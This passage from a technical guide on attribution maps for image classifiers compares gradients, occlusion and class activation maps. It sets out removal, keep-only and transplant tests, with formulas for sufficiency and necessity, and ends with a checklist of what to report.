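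Gradients become informative if there are limits on how steep and how curved the function is. Suppose a pixel's gradient is zero and that gradient can change by at most 0.5 per unit of brightness. Changing the pixel from white to black can then alter the score by at most 0.5 × 1² / 2 = 0.25. If the limit is 10 instead, the score could change by as much as 5. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave image classifiers to future work, but they point out that the results fit the clearer gradient maps of adversarially trained networks.

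### Patterns of disagreement and what to test next

The table lists common patterns, their likely causes and a test that could separate them. More than one cause may apply.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient strong, occlusion blank | The patch is too small, the fill resembles the area, or other evidence makes up for the loss | Change the fill and patch size, then cover the area together with possible copies |
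| Gradient blank, occlusion strong | The score is flat near the image, or the patch itself affects it | Try a second fill, then integrated gradients from the fill colour |
| Gradient negative, occlusion positive | The evidence is dark, such as a car's tyre | Multiply the gradient by (pixel − fill) and compare again |
| Occlusion broad, CAM narrow | The patch has blurred the evidence, or the CAM has missed part of it | Use smaller patches, then keep only the narrow area and only the broad one |
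| CAM bright, gradient and occlusion blank | Grad-CAM has credited an area that has no effect, or the evidence is redundant | Compute HiResCAM at the same layer, then cover possible copies together |
| Early CAM and gradient both follow outlines, occlusion doesn't | The maps mostly show edges | Compute the maps for another class and compare them with an edge detector |
| Maps agree on a coarse grid but not on a fine one | The methods find the same region but not the same details | Report the region, and test any important detail by covering it |
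| All blank over a suspected shortcut | The shortcut has several copies, or the classifier doesn't use it | Cover all the copies at once |

A narrow map isn't necessarily more precise. In a study of hand signs, Ahmed and Syfullah found that Grad-CAM++ marked a compact area around the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. When they kept only the Grad-CAM++ area, the network's confidence fell by 97.40 per cent on average. They conclude that the broader map was more faithful because the network used evidence from the whole hand. The test shows that the narrow area wasn't enough, but it favours broad maps because they leave more of the photograph intact. A fairer comparison would keep the same number of pixels from each map.

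Occlusion shouldn't automatically decide such cases either. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) compared several faster methods with occlusion on a prostate cancer classifier. When the researchers removed tissue in order of its importance on each map, all the CAM-based methods did significantly better than occlusion. They also showed an expert the CAM and HiResCAM maps of 87 slides, but withheld the occlusion maps to avoid influencing him. He found that both marked the cancer patterns known from earlier occlusion maps, and that CAM also marked the patterns of non-cancerous tissue.

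### Removing, keeping and transplanting the region

Whether or not the maps agree, the way to settle where the evidence lies is to change the image and run the classifier again. The user should use the maps to choose which region to change before seeing any results. Three interventions test different things.

One test is to replace the region with realistic content that lacks the suspected evidence, such as clean tissue over a hospital's mark. A realistic fill can accidentally restore the evidence, so the test also needs a run with a plain or blurred fill. Removing a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image provides a control.

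Keeping only the region and replacing everything else shows how much of the score remains. Doing the same with an equally large region from elsewhere again provides a comparison.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, give formulas for these two tests. For a region S and a model response between 0 and 1,

sufficiency = response when only S remains

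necessity = 1 − response when S is removed

The six-pixel classifier shows why both are needed. The fill is 0, and the full score is 2.

| Region | Score when only it remains | Score when it is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels 5 and 6, on which the maps agree | 1 | 1 |
| Pixels 1, 5 and 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Pixels 1, 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6 | 2 | 0 |

Only a region containing all the evidence keeps the full score when shown alone and leaves no score when removed. The whole image would also pass both tests, so passing them does little to locate the evidence unless the region is small.

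If the region the methods agree on fails, the missing evidence may lie in several regions that raise the score only together. Adding one pixel at a time to a blank image can miss such a combination. For example, after pixel 1 is added, there may be no other single pixel that raises the score, even though adding pixels 5 and 6 together would. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, therefore searches for whole sets of regions. It samples many sets of a fixed size, keeps the highest-scoring ones and uses them to guide the next round of sampling. Testing every set is rarely practical, since there are more than 4 billion ways to choose 8 regions out of 64.

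The two tests also depend on their settings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether to follow the predicted or the true class. When a classifier has made a mistake, the tests should follow the predicted class, because the aim is to explain the answer it gave.

**Paste the region into other images.** This transplant test asks whether the region can raise the class score outside its original surroundings.

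1. Choose about 100 images that the classifier assigns to other classes.
2. Paste the region into each one at the same size and position, with softened edges. Record the change in the class logit.
3. Paste a control region of the same size and shape from elsewhere in the original image, and record that change too.
4. Subtract the control's change from the region's change in each image, and report the average difference and its uncertainty.

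Suppose the region raises the logit by 2.4 on average and the control raises it by 0.4, an average difference of 2.0. If the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of that average is 0.3. This would be strong evidence that the region's content supports the class, beyond any effect of pasting.

Transplanting a region can reveal redundant evidence that removal misses. If a radiograph has the same mark in two corners, pasting one copy into an unmarked radiograph should raise the score. A negative result is harder to interpret because the region may affect the score only in its original setting. The green star, for example, changed the classifier's answer on a wallet but wasn't meant to affect other objects. Pasting the region with more of its surroundings can test this.

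### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses attributions. Adapted to the three methods, it asks for:

1. the model, its training data, the image and the exact output explained
2. the size of the features, and any smoothing, clipping or rescaling before display
3. the baseline or fill value
4. what "removing" a feature means, including the patch size and stride for occlusion
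5. the path or sampling scheme, where the method has one
6. the mathematical properties that the method has and lacks, such as completeness
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the resulting uncertainty
8. the result of a randomisation test
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses of the method in this setting

For class activation maps, the report should also list the formula and the layer. A comparison of methods should add the common grid, the sign convention, and the agreement between each pair of methods, along with that pair's control values. It should also include the results of all three interventions, including any that failed to confirm the region where the maps agreed.
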